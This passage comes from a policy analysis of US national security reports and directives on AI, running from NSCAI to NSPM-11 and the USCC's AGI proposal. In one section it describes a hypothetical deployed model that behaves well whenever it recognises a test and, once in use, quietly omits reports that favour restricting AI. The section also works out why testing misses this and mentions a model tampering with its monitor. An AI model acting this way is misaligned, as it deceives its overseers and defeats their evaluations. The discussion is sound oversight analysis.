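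NSCAI said that traditional test and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) was not good enough for AI, that agencies had no common way to measure trustworthiness, and that the government would need "an entirely new type of TEVV". Testers can check the rules a programmer wrote for conventional software, but a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data, and that behaviour may change when engineers retrain the system or when conditions no longer match the data. NSCAI therefore wanted the Pentagon to test continuously, share testing tools across the department and build ranges that combine real equipment with simulations. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to supply standards, metrics and tools, and keep them up to date.

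NSCAI found that only the Pentagon had a dedicated official for responsible AI. In other national security agencies, people usually did the job part-time, as volunteers. The commission wanted every such agency and each branch of the armed services to have a full-time senior official with a say in purchasing. It also proposed a standing group of experts whom agencies could consult, including specialists in attacks on AI.

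The last area is accountability. Agencies and their oversight bodies had told the commission they could not see enough of what the agencies' systems were doing, and suppliers wanted to know what record-keeping they had to build in. NSCAI recommended audits and reports, a review mechanism for the riskiest systems, appeals for people harmed by a decision, and policies that let staff raise concerns about irresponsible development. It noted that spies could exploit the extra sensors and logging needed for this.

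Most of these recommendations are good engineering practice, and agencies could have acted on much of them immediately. But for testing, the commissioners asked for methods that nobody had yet invented, which causes a problem for their chapter on weapons.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

In the fourth chapter of the final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the NSCAI commissioners judged that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human authorises their use. They also judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure that American weapons are safe and reliable, but found little evidence that rivals have equally strict procedures. They concluded that the United States should not support a global ban on autonomous weapons.

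The commissioners argued that once a commander has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the remaining steps without a person approving each one, and the commander is still accountable. How often it should stop for approval depends on how predictable its behaviour and surroundings are, how serious the threat is, and how much time there is. A weapon that operates for a long period in a city may need more frequent approval than one under the sea. The commissioners thought a rule requiring approval at every step might push commanders towards cruder, unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

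The commissioners' faith in existing procedures rested largely on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. It requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, and it requires new tests whenever a revision changes how the weapon operates. But in chapter 7 the commissioners wrote that traditional testing was insufficient for AI and that agencies lacked common metrics. This is hard to reconcile with chapter 4, because a directive that requires rigorous tests can't ensure that a weapon is safe if the right tests don't exist yet. Chapter 4 refers readers to the reforms in chapter 7, so the commissioners evidently saw the connection, and they should have made their second judgment conditional on those reforms.

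The commission gave several reasons for rejecting a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Inspectors could not verify compliance without access to the code inside foreign weapons, which no military would want to allow. Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would mostly restrain countries that obey the law. If some American allies signed and the United States did not, American and allied forces might find it harder to fight together.

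The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted this position with that of human rights and arms control campaigners, who doubt that fully autonomous weapons can ever comply with the laws of war. The commissioners had the stronger argument on verification, at least for weapons whose autonomy depends on software that an owner can change overnight. They were less convincing on definitions, since governments often settle a treaty's definitions while negotiating it. They were open to limits on specific technologies if inspectors could one day verify them, and asked the Pentagon and the Energy Department to work on verification methods.

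NSCAI recommended that the United States declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, repeat this in its next Nuclear Posture Review, and press Russia and China to say the same. The report said AI could still help with early warning, for example by comparing several sensors to rule out a false alarm. It also mentioned public reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch, and noted that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to make an equivalent commitment.

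Nobody could verify such a pledge either, but the commissioners thought it would still help. They described a country that would rather not automate but does so out of fear that its rival has. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The commissioners called it a classic prisoner's dilemma, which isn't quite right, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by automating no matter what its rival does, so a promise that nobody can check is worth very little.

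Suppose a country values the outcome at 4 if both sides keep humans in charge, 3 if it alone automates, 2 if both automate and 0 if only its rival does. Let *q* be the country's estimate of the probability that its rival keeps humans in charge. Keeping humans in charge then has an expected value of 4*q*, and automating has an expected value of 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). The country will prefer to keep humans in charge if *q* is above two thirds, so a pledge that raises *q* from 0.6 to 0.7 changes its decision. If automating alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and the country would prefer to automate at any value of *q*.

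These invented numbers also illustrate a possible reason the commissioners could support one unverifiable promise and oppose another. An automated launch system frightens its owner as well as its enemies, whereas a faster autonomous drone gives its owner an advantage even over a rival without one. The weak point, which the commissioners admitted in a note, is that a leader might automate because he trusts machines more than his officers to carry out a launch order. Another country's pledge would not reassure him about his officers.

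The commissioners also wanted the United States to discuss the risks of military AI with Russia and China. The United States and Russia already had a security dialogue that could take up the risk of AI escalating a crisis. China had resisted a similar arrangement for nearly a decade, but its experts had recently joined several unofficial discussions on the safety of military AI, which the commissioners took as a sign that Beijing might want formal talks. American officials could use those talks to explain why unsafe systems might start a conflict that neither side intended, and to press for rigorous testing. For weapons already spreading, the commissioners suggested features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming them.

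### What the commissioners wrote about AGI

The January draft has a short passage headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". AI systems of the time were poor at learning without labelled examples, carrying skills from one task to another and using common sense, all of which people do routinely. The commissioners described a debate over whether AGI would come from a few specific breakthroughs or from steady progress along several dimensions. They expected AGI to have an "enormous impact" on the economy, society and security. They wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but that the United States "should not shy away" from working towards them.

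The commission cited no forecast for "decades away", and the phrase is hard to reconcile with its statement two pages earlier that the future of AI is difficult to predict. The commission had also pointed out there that five years before, few people would have expected programs that write text almost indistinguishable from a person's. The "decades away" passage also doesn't discuss what might go wrong if the work succeeded.

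The final version, in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, opens as the draft did, by remarking that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies" quite unlike human ones. But on page 36 the commissioners acknowledged that more general AI could be dangerous and called for work to align AI systems with human values. Neither statement was in the draft. NSCAI had set AGI aside in 2019, so this was a real change, even though the safety organisations had made no recommendation about alignment.

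The terms "alignment", "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" and "loss of control" do not appear in the executive summary or the official web summaries of chapters 4 and 7, even in footnotes. A member of Congress who read only those pages would not have learned that the commission had any view on the subject. An appendix contains an abridged version of *Key Considerations*, so agencies could still find the commission's earlier advice on goals and values there. But the commissioners did not make alignment one of the five areas in chapter 7, where they set out the conditions for using a system.

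### A model that passes its tests

Suppose an intelligence agency follows chapter 7 and buys a general-purpose language model to summarise reports. The model passes every test, but once it is on the agency's network, it starts leaving out any report that argues for restricting AI systems. It acquired this tendency in training, without anyone tampering with it, and it behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being tested.

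The earlier formula now gives the wrong answer, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in trials as in use. Say that it leaves out such a report on 5% of the occasions when it believes it is in real use, and never when it recognises a test. It recognises 99% of tests. Its failure rate in testing is then

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

and its chance of passing 1,000 trials is (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. From 1,000 clean trials the agency would conclude that the model fails less than 0.3% of the time, when the true rate in use is at least sixteen times as high. More trials of the same kind would help, but only because the model sometimes slips up. If it recognised every test, no number of trials would be enough.

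The table applies NSCAI's main recommendations to this model.

| Recommendation | Would it help? | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate monitoring while the system runs | Yes, quite a lot | The monitor can tell a bad summary from a good one |
| Research on interpretability | Possibly more than anything else | Researchers can find the tendency inside a large model |
| Designs that limit the damage from a failure | Yes | The agency keeps the model's access narrow |
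| Audits and ways for staff to raise concerns | Somewhat | An analyst notices what is missing |
| Continuous testing, and new tests for each new use | A little | The model doesn't recognise the tests |
| Labels that state a system's narrow task | Hardly at all | The system has one narrow task |
| Components that check their own output | No | The component is trying to get the right answer |

The most helpful recommendations concern the system after deployment or its internal workings. The commissioners also wrote that monitoring must itself be protected against tampering. They were thinking of foreign spies, but the advice applies equally to a model that might interfere with its own monitor. Such a model would have an excellent record, so training users to trust a system in line with its record could make matters worse.

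In its draft, the commission called for an understanding of how AI "might operate differently in the real world than in a testbed". It was concerned with systems that meet conditions they can't handle. A more capable system handles more conditions, so on this view the problem should gradually shrink as AI advances.

Misalignment may not shrink in the same way. A CNAS (2026) paper on alignment for the national security community argues that misalignment can emerge from training without any adversary and may grow worse as systems become more capable. It also notes that many of the same tools detect both misaligned models and models that an enemy has corrupted. NSCAI's recommendations against attack would therefore help somewhat with misalignment, even though the commission's account of why AI fails omits it.

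It would be unfair to expect much more from a report finished in early 2021, because the systems that agencies were buying then were narrow. NSCAI described them as hard to interpret, dependent on large amounts of labelled data and unreliable when conditions changed, and those were the faults that officers needed help with. Other experts also thought general AI was a long way off. CNA (2020), a research organisation that advises the US military, called AGI "at best, decades off" and warned that people mistook existing systems for it. AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of the field, concluded in 2021 that machine-learning methods were "still far from producing fully general AI systems", though it saw important progress towards generality.

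This defence works well for chapter 7 but less well for the draft's phrase "decades away", because the commissioners had already admitted that language models had surprised nearly everyone. They could have said that they did not know when AGI would arrive and asked what agencies should do if it came early. By 2026, only five years after the commission reported, CNAS was reviewing evidence of misalignment in frontier models.

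### What the safety organisations got

In their 2020 submission, the safety organisations GCRI, FLI and CHAI had praised NSCAI's special projects on the pandemic but asked it to make infectious disease part of its main work. In the final report, the commissioners wrote that COVID-19 and climate change showed the need for a broader idea of national security, and that biosecurity must become a "top-tier priority". They also now recommended formal talks with both Russia and China, which gave the organisations much of what they wanted on diplomacy. The commissioners' proposals for robustness research and for protecting staff who raise concerns were also close to what the organisations had requested.

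They got less of what they wanted on testing, where they had sought strict tests with few exceptions and regular outside checks. NSCAI called for new testing methods, audits and reviews of high-risk systems, but it set no rule for when an agency could hurry testing. In its chapter on weapons, it expressed confidence in the Pentagon's own procedures. The commissioners adopted most of the ideas that did little to limit the Pentagon's freedom of action.

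### Which recommendations survived

The clearest success was on nuclear weapons. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use these weapons. Russia did not join them. The United States broke off its strategic talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American and Chinese officials did not hold their first formal meeting on AI until May 2024.

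The State Department launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and dozens of countries endorsed it. It is not binding, and neither Russia nor China signed. The Pentagon had revised Directive 3000.09 a month earlier and kept its senior review requirement.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework gives organisations a way to identify and measure risks, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum standard for passing, so it supplies only part of what NSCAI asked for. Congress had also ordered the framework before the commission's final report came out, so it is hard to credit to chapter 7 of that report. Congress had by then also ordered the creation of NAIAC, the president's advisory committee on AI, so it is equally hard to credit to the chapter, although it resembled the standing group of experts in the report.

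NSCAI had wanted senior officials whose main duty was the responsible use of AI. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, but their job is to promote the use of AI as well as to manage its risks. An official with both duties will find it easier to show progress on adoption, because prevented accidents can't be counted.

The most obvious reversal was in testing. NSCAI had called a new kind of TEVV a priority and wanted the Pentagon to build the capacity to do it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation, which independently oversees the testing of major weapons, to cut its staff by about half. The office's work covers much more than AI, but its remaining staff would have less time to develop the methods the commissioners thought were missing.

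The recommendations on competition had stronger backing than those on safety. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, with about $39 billion in incentives for making chips in the United States, and two months later the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. In 2023 the National Science Foundation started a programme worth about $20 million on safe learning systems, the kind of research the commissioners had called for on page 36. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had paid for Danzig's report.

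## 2022 to 2024: loss of control enters US national security documents

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, twenty months after NSCAI submitted its final report. Officials could now try a capable language model, and over the next year developers of such models began to warn about them in public. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified about AI risks to a Senate subcommittee, and OpenAI announced a research team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people.

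After these warnings, officials drafting government papers on loss of control in 2023 could cite the companies that were trying to build AGI. In 2020, the safety organisations had cited an essay by Henry Kissinger to support their one sentence on AGI.

### A report for the non-proliferation bureau

Slightly earlier, in October 2022, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which tries to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, had commissioned a $250,000 study from Gladstone AI, according to VentureBeat. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates the commission to November and describes Gladstone as a four-person firm, founded the year before to write such reports and brief officials. Gladstone called its work the first assessment of the risks from "weaponized and misaligned AI", in a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase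 the safety and security of advanced AI*.

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) reports on a thirteen-month study. The team said they had talked to more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, AI safety organisations, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies. Informal contacts may speak more freely, but readers can't check who they were or how the team chose them.

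The title page carries a disclaimer that the contents are the authors' responsibility and don't reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. When the report came out on March 11, 2024, *TIME* called it "government-commissioned" in its headline and quoted its warning of an "extinction-level" threat, according to an extract on the site OODA Loop. The headline was accurate, but a hurried reader could easily have thought the warning came from the government itself.

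### Weaponisation and loss of control

Harris and colleagues described two kinds of catastrophic risk. Weaponisation is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example through cyberattacks, disinformation or the design of biological weapons. Loss of control would happen if a future system became so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". They attributed this to a failure to align AGI, by which they meant AI that outperforms people in every economically or strategically important domain. Danzig had used "loss of control" in 2018 to cover accidents and sabotage too, so the new meaning was narrower and more drastic.

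They argued that the spread of AI technology makes both risks worse. If spies steal a model from a badly guarded company, they can use it against the United States. Each additional organisation that can train an advanced model might also lose control of it. Competition adds to the danger by pushing companies to spend on capabilities at the expense of safety and security. This reasoning resembles the case against nuclear proliferation, which the bureau also works on, and the proposed remedies resemble those it already used: export controls, monitoring and an international agency to verify compliance.

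Mowshowitz (2024), a writer on AI, accepted most of this picture in a long review, *On the Gladstone Report*, but noticed that it left out a way people could lose control even if alignment did not fail in the sense the report meant. Companies and governments might hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until nobody can take them back. Neither better alignment research nor better security for model weights would prevent that.

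### Compute limits and licences

Harris and colleagues proposed starting with steps a president could take within one to three years. These included an observatory to follow AI progress, temporary safeguards for developers, a task force to oversee them, and controls on the supply of advanced chips. The government would also fund alignment research and prepare contingency plans. Congress would then set criminal and civil liability for harm and create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license the development and deployment of advanced AI. NSCAI had proposed nothing like a licence for private developers. The plan's last step was for the United States to try to write similar safeguards into international law.

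The plan measures risk partly by the "AI breakout timeline", the time somebody would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. The term echoes nuclear "breakout", the time a country needs to produce enough material for a bomb. A simple version is

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *u*)

where *C* is the number of operations that training requires, *N* is the number of chips, *r* is each chip's top speed and *u* is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and training achieves 40% of that. About 1,100 chips would then be enough to train an equivalent of GPT-4 in 18 months, the margin that Harris and colleagues used as an example. A regulator who wanted to preserve the margin would have to keep untrusted groups below that number.

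The margin shrinks as methods improve. If researchers find a way to halve *C*, the same chips can do the job in nine months. Several readers made this objection under Mowshowitz's review, and one added that a legal limit on computing power would give developers a strong reason to look for such improvements. A limit could still delay developers by a few years, but it would keep working after that only if a regulator were willing to keep lowering it.

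The full report illustrates licensing with four tiers. The table compares its thresholds, in training operations, with those that Mowshowitz thought realistic.

| Tier | Example in the report | Mowshowitz's alternative | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | Developers check whether the model's abilities put it in a higher tier |
| 3 | 10²⁴ | At least 10²⁵, more likely 10²⁶ | Approval and strict protection of the weights |
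| 4 | 10²⁵ | At least 10²⁷, more likely 10²⁸ | No training for the time being |

By the estimate above, GPT-4 would have fallen in the forbidden tier, although the public had been using it for a year. *TIME* described the example as a limit just above GPT-4. Edouard Harris, the lead author, replied under the review that the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". He wrote that the field was changing too fast for any fixed number to stay useful, so the regulator should choose. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought readers would treat such numbers as proposals anyway, so authors should print the ones they would pick. That seems right, because the cost of a licensing system depends mostly on how many models need a licence.

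The report had a good answer for critics worried about competition with China. Rules that stop foreign spies from stealing American models help the United States keep its lead, even if they slow its companies a little. The report had a weaker answer for people who doubt that a government agency could regulate AI well. Mowshowitz thought the best arguments against regulating AI were this doubt and the danger that large companies would bend the rules in their favour, and he complained that the report left both out. He still favoured licensing, at higher thresholds.

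### The evidence and the authors' interests

Mowshowitz agreed with the warnings but thought they would not persuade an informed sceptic. The section on whether companies could prevent a loss of control relied on quotations from three worried insiders. If only one person in twenty shared their fears, a sample of 200 would still contain about ten such people, so three quotations do not show whether the fears were widespread. He wanted to know what share of the people interviewed thought their company was unprepared, which the team could presumably have counted.

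The report also gave insiders' estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in 2024, which ranged from 4% to 20%. Mowshowitz pointed out that the question was vague enough for an election to count as a catastrophe. No AI catastrophe occurred that year, but that is little evidence about the estimates' accuracy, since even the highest implied an 80% chance that none would occur.

Gladstone acknowledged in the report that the size of the risk from loss of control was uncertain and that, without direct evidence, the case rested on theory. The executive summary has fourteen references. One is an academic paper on why AI systems might seek power, two are to Gladstone's own earlier work, and the rest are company statements, news stories, testimony and a tweet. They show that leading developers took the danger seriously, which was worth telling the State Department, but they don't show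 how likely it was.

Other critics were harsher. VentureBeat reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, declined to comment but endorsed a post apparently mocking the survey as unscientific. William Falcon of Lightning AI called the idea that open-source AI could cause extinction "very silly". The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed to Edouard Harris's interest in the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips. That is information about his background, but it isn't a reason to think he is wrong.

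A possible conflict of interest was a more serious concern. Beall had left Gladstone to run a political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety, which launched on the day the report came out. He told VentureBeat that he planned to raise millions of dollars. His co-author Jeremie Harris replied that the group was entirely independent of Gladstone and that the firm had no say in the timing. He also said that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a stake in its findings.

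This reply addresses donors but not customers. Gladstone AI's business was briefing officials on AI risk, and in June 2024 it promoted a policy guide for Congress with praise from a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security. Such a firm gains when officials worry more about AI. Defence consultants in general have the same incentive, which is a reason to ask them for better evidence.

### Safety reports under a defence production law

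On October 30, 2023, while the Gladstone team was still at work, President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). A president needs a law's permission to impose duties on private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. This Korean War law gives the government powers over industries the military may need, including the power to demand information from companies. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) describes the result as a mandatory survey of the industrial base. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024), the official purpose was to ensure that American industry could supply products and services for defence.

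The duty applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or acquiring very large computing clusters. The order's definition of these models gave three examples of serious danger. A model might help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. The third example put loss of control into a presidential order with legal force, a little over four months before the Gladstone report appeared.

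In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The rule followed a pilot survey, according to Mondaq's *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, and would have covered development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-team tests. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, including their plans for the next six months.

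A cluster at the reporting threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for models, in 10⁶ seconds. That is about twelve days at full speed, or about a month at 40% of it. Commerce would therefore learn about any machine that could quickly train a model large enough to be reported. GPT-4 was at roughly a fifth of the model threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models rather than existing products.

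The reporting duty was much weaker than a licensing requirement. Companies had to disclose the results of their safety tests, but they didn't have to achieve any particular result, and officials could not use the reports to block a release. Still, the government would have learned about a dangerous model directly from its developer.

### The Homeland Security board

Biden's order also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals. The department named the 22 members of its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divides responsibilities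 among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government.

The board dealt mostly with how hospitals and utilities should use AI, and its framework was voluntary. In January 2025 the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board's.

### Who tests for which danger

Executive Order 14110 had called for a separate policy on national security. Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* puts the memorandum at nearly 40 pages. Much of it is about adopting AI faster, attracting foreign experts and protecting American companies from spies.

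Its section on risk assigned particular agencies to test frontier models. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, founded the year before, became the main contact for developers and could test their models only with their consent.

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute | Energy and Homeland Security, with the institute, to plan them |
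| Nuclear and radiological threats | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Systems acting autonomously | AI Safety Institute | Nobody named |

The Energy Department had to finish its first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It also had to test modified versions where appropriate, because further training can bring out abilities the original model doesn't show. The institute had 180 days to test at least two models before their public release. It would check whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other models that could do the same.

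The unclassified text comes no closer than this to discussing loss of control, and it never uses the phrase. The subject had reached a national security memorandum, but it got less institutional support than the other risks. Agencies with classified intelligence and their own laboratories would look for cyber and nuclear dangers, while autonomy was left to a small civilian institute with no classified counterpart. This difference is partly defensible, because testing a model's nuclear knowledge requires nuclear secrets, while testing whether it will disobey its operators mostly doesn't.

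The timetable was also a weakness. The earliest deadline for any of this testing was 120 days after Biden signed the memorandum, but he left office after 88 days, so his successor would decide how much of the testing continued.

### How the memorandum defined safety, and what it banned

The White House defined AI safety as ways to reduce harm to people from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior". AI security meant protecting AI systems, including their training data, from attack, theft and damage. Deliberate misuse therefore counted as a safety problem, which explains why an institute with "safety" in its name was testing whether models could help to make chemical weapons. Zhao later recommended the same division, based on whether the harm comes from an AI system or is done to it.

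The definition helped bring safety research and security work together, but it also made "safety" harder to interpret. An official could report progress on AI safety after working only on chemical weapons risks, even if no one had examined whether models do what their developers intend.

The memorandum left the list of forbidden uses to a companion framework, which the White House issued the same day. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their right to free speech, to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They also had to keep a human in the loop on nuclear weapons, as Biden had promised in 2022.

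Only the nuclear ban directly concerns loss of control. The other three restrict what officials may do with a system that works as intended. For "high-impact" uses that it did not ban, the White House required agencies to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and keep monitoring it. Each agency had to set up a process for waiving these requirements and keep an annual inventory of its high-impact uses.

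The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) called the memorandum a "critical step" and praised the authority it gave to the AI Safety Institute. FLI also warned against a purely competitive approach, as it had in its joint submission to NSCAI, and asked the government to replace voluntary commitments with compulsory ones. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that national security agencies would be left to police themselves. Miller and Lennett's *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (2024) reported that the administration's stated purpose was to "galvanize" the government's adoption of AI.

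In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Castro (2024) was instead pleased that Biden took the threat of losing the global AI race seriously. Castro and the Future of Life Institute could both welcome the document because it promised speed and caution without ranking them. Of the institute's complaints, the one about voluntary testing was the most important for loss of control, because a company that suspected its model might deceive its overseers could decline to submit it.

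### What survived the change of administration

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note to the US Code on CustomsMobile. This removed the basis for the Commerce Department's reporting rule, which was still only a proposal. Trump left the memorandum formally in place until June 5, 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That wording would cover the companion framework and its list of banned uses.

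NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's memorandum, was in force in December 2026. It does not define AI safety, but it requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerability" means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. Trump told agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities, and gave the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. In this respect NSPM-11 deals with loss of control more directly than Biden's memorandum did.

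NSPM-11 does so only for systems the government uses. It assigns nobody to test commercial models for biological, nuclear or autonomous dangers before their public release, although the renamed AI Safety Institute still tests for some of these under other instructions. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify, without the government's knowledge and approval, a system that the armed forces or intelligence agencies depend on. This protects troops from a supplier that would shut off or alter a system in a crisis, but it also means that a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a deployed model needs permission to fix it.

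NSPM-11 explicitly bans censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. Its public text has no equivalent of the rule on nuclear decisions, though Trump also ordered a classified annex.

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on commercial models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order, also in force in December 2026, the NSA's director decides which models have such advanced cyber abilities that they count as "covered frontier models". The director's decision is based on classified tests of what a model can do, which avoids relying on a computing threshold that goes out of date. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. The order only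 asks other agencies to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes the body that led unclassified testing under Biden.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described NSPM-11 as a shift from "cautious governance first" to speed first, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. But Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), saw the two June directives as more cautious than Trump's earlier policy, which had left companies relatively unconstrained.

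*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, compares the memorandums. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, found "more continuity than change" in policy for national security agencies. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that Trump had moved testing from a civilian standards body into the national security agencies.

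Horowitz is largely right about how agencies use AI, since both presidents wanted faster adoption with commanders accountable for the results. Nguyen's description needs a qualification. Under Biden's memorandum, agencies already had to evaluate the systems they bought, and the civilian institute had the separate job of finding out whether models were dangerous before their public release. Trump's directives give the NSA the cyber part of that job but assign nobody to check whether a commercial model would act against its developer's intentions.

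## November 2024 to 2026: the commissions on China and on biotechnology

On November 19, 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed his memorandum, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed that the United States race to build AGI. The USCC advises Congress on how the economic relationship with China affects American security. The proposal was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved. The newsletter essay *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* describes the commission as well respected in Washington and says that the AGI proposal set off AI policy researchers' phones all at once.

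### A "Manhattan Project-like" programme

The commission asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original project was the Army's secret effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Under the USCC's proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The recommendation gives no budget, deadline or lead agency.

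The commission also wanted the defence secretary to give a "DX rating" to items that AI developers need. DX is the highest priority rating for government defence orders, and a supplier must fill a DX order before any other. A chip maker, for example, might have to supply the AGI programme before its commercial customers. The rating system is based on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used a year earlier to make developers report their safety tests.

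The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the full recommendation, defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". The commissioners added that such systems would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that did every job as well as a competent professional would meet the first standard but not the second, which is close to what most researchers call superintelligence. The difference matters a lot for a programme with open-ended funding, because Congress would need to know when to stop paying. The trade site MeriTalk quoted the second standard as "usurp the sharpest human minds", a more alarming verb that the official text no longer contains.

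### The evidence behind the proposal

The commissioners compared the United States and China on chips, computing power, models and data, and found the United States ahead in most of them. They cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in making the most advanced logic chips in large volumes. China had put more than $150 billion of state money into its chip industry since 2014 and had just raised another $47.5 billion. Export controls had slowed its progress, but Chinese companies could get around them by renting computing power abroad and using the chips over the internet, which involves no export.

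Estimates of how far Chinese models lagged varied widely. Engineers interviewed by the *New York Times* in February 2024 put Chinese companies at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said in April that the gap was at least two years. By June, some analysts thought that models from Baidu and Zhipu AI roughly matched GPT-4 on certain measures. The share of the world's elite AI researchers working in the United States fell from 65% in 2019 to 57% in 2022, while China's share rose from under 3% to 12%.

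This is decent evidence that the United States had a lead and could lose it, but not that anyone knew how to build AGI or how long it would take, or that China had a crash programme to build it. The commissioners did not connect their comparison of chips, computing power, models and data to AGI. They also referred to OpenAI's "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, which suggests that nobody with technical knowledge checked that passage closely.

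The commissioners don't seem to have noticed that the chapter also contains an argument against their proposal. They wrote that China's state-led technology programmes waste money, and quoted researchers who found that most of its government investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions". Their own programme would spend public money through competing private companies, so it might do better. But they gave no reason to think American companies, which were already spending heavily on AI, needed a government programme to stay ahead.

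Commissioner Jacob Helberg made a more general argument to Reuters that the countries quickest to exploit a period of fast technical change often gain power over the others. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the Pentagon. His argument is reasonable for most technologies, but it holds for AGI only if the country that builds the system can control it.

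### Where the commissioners saw safety problems

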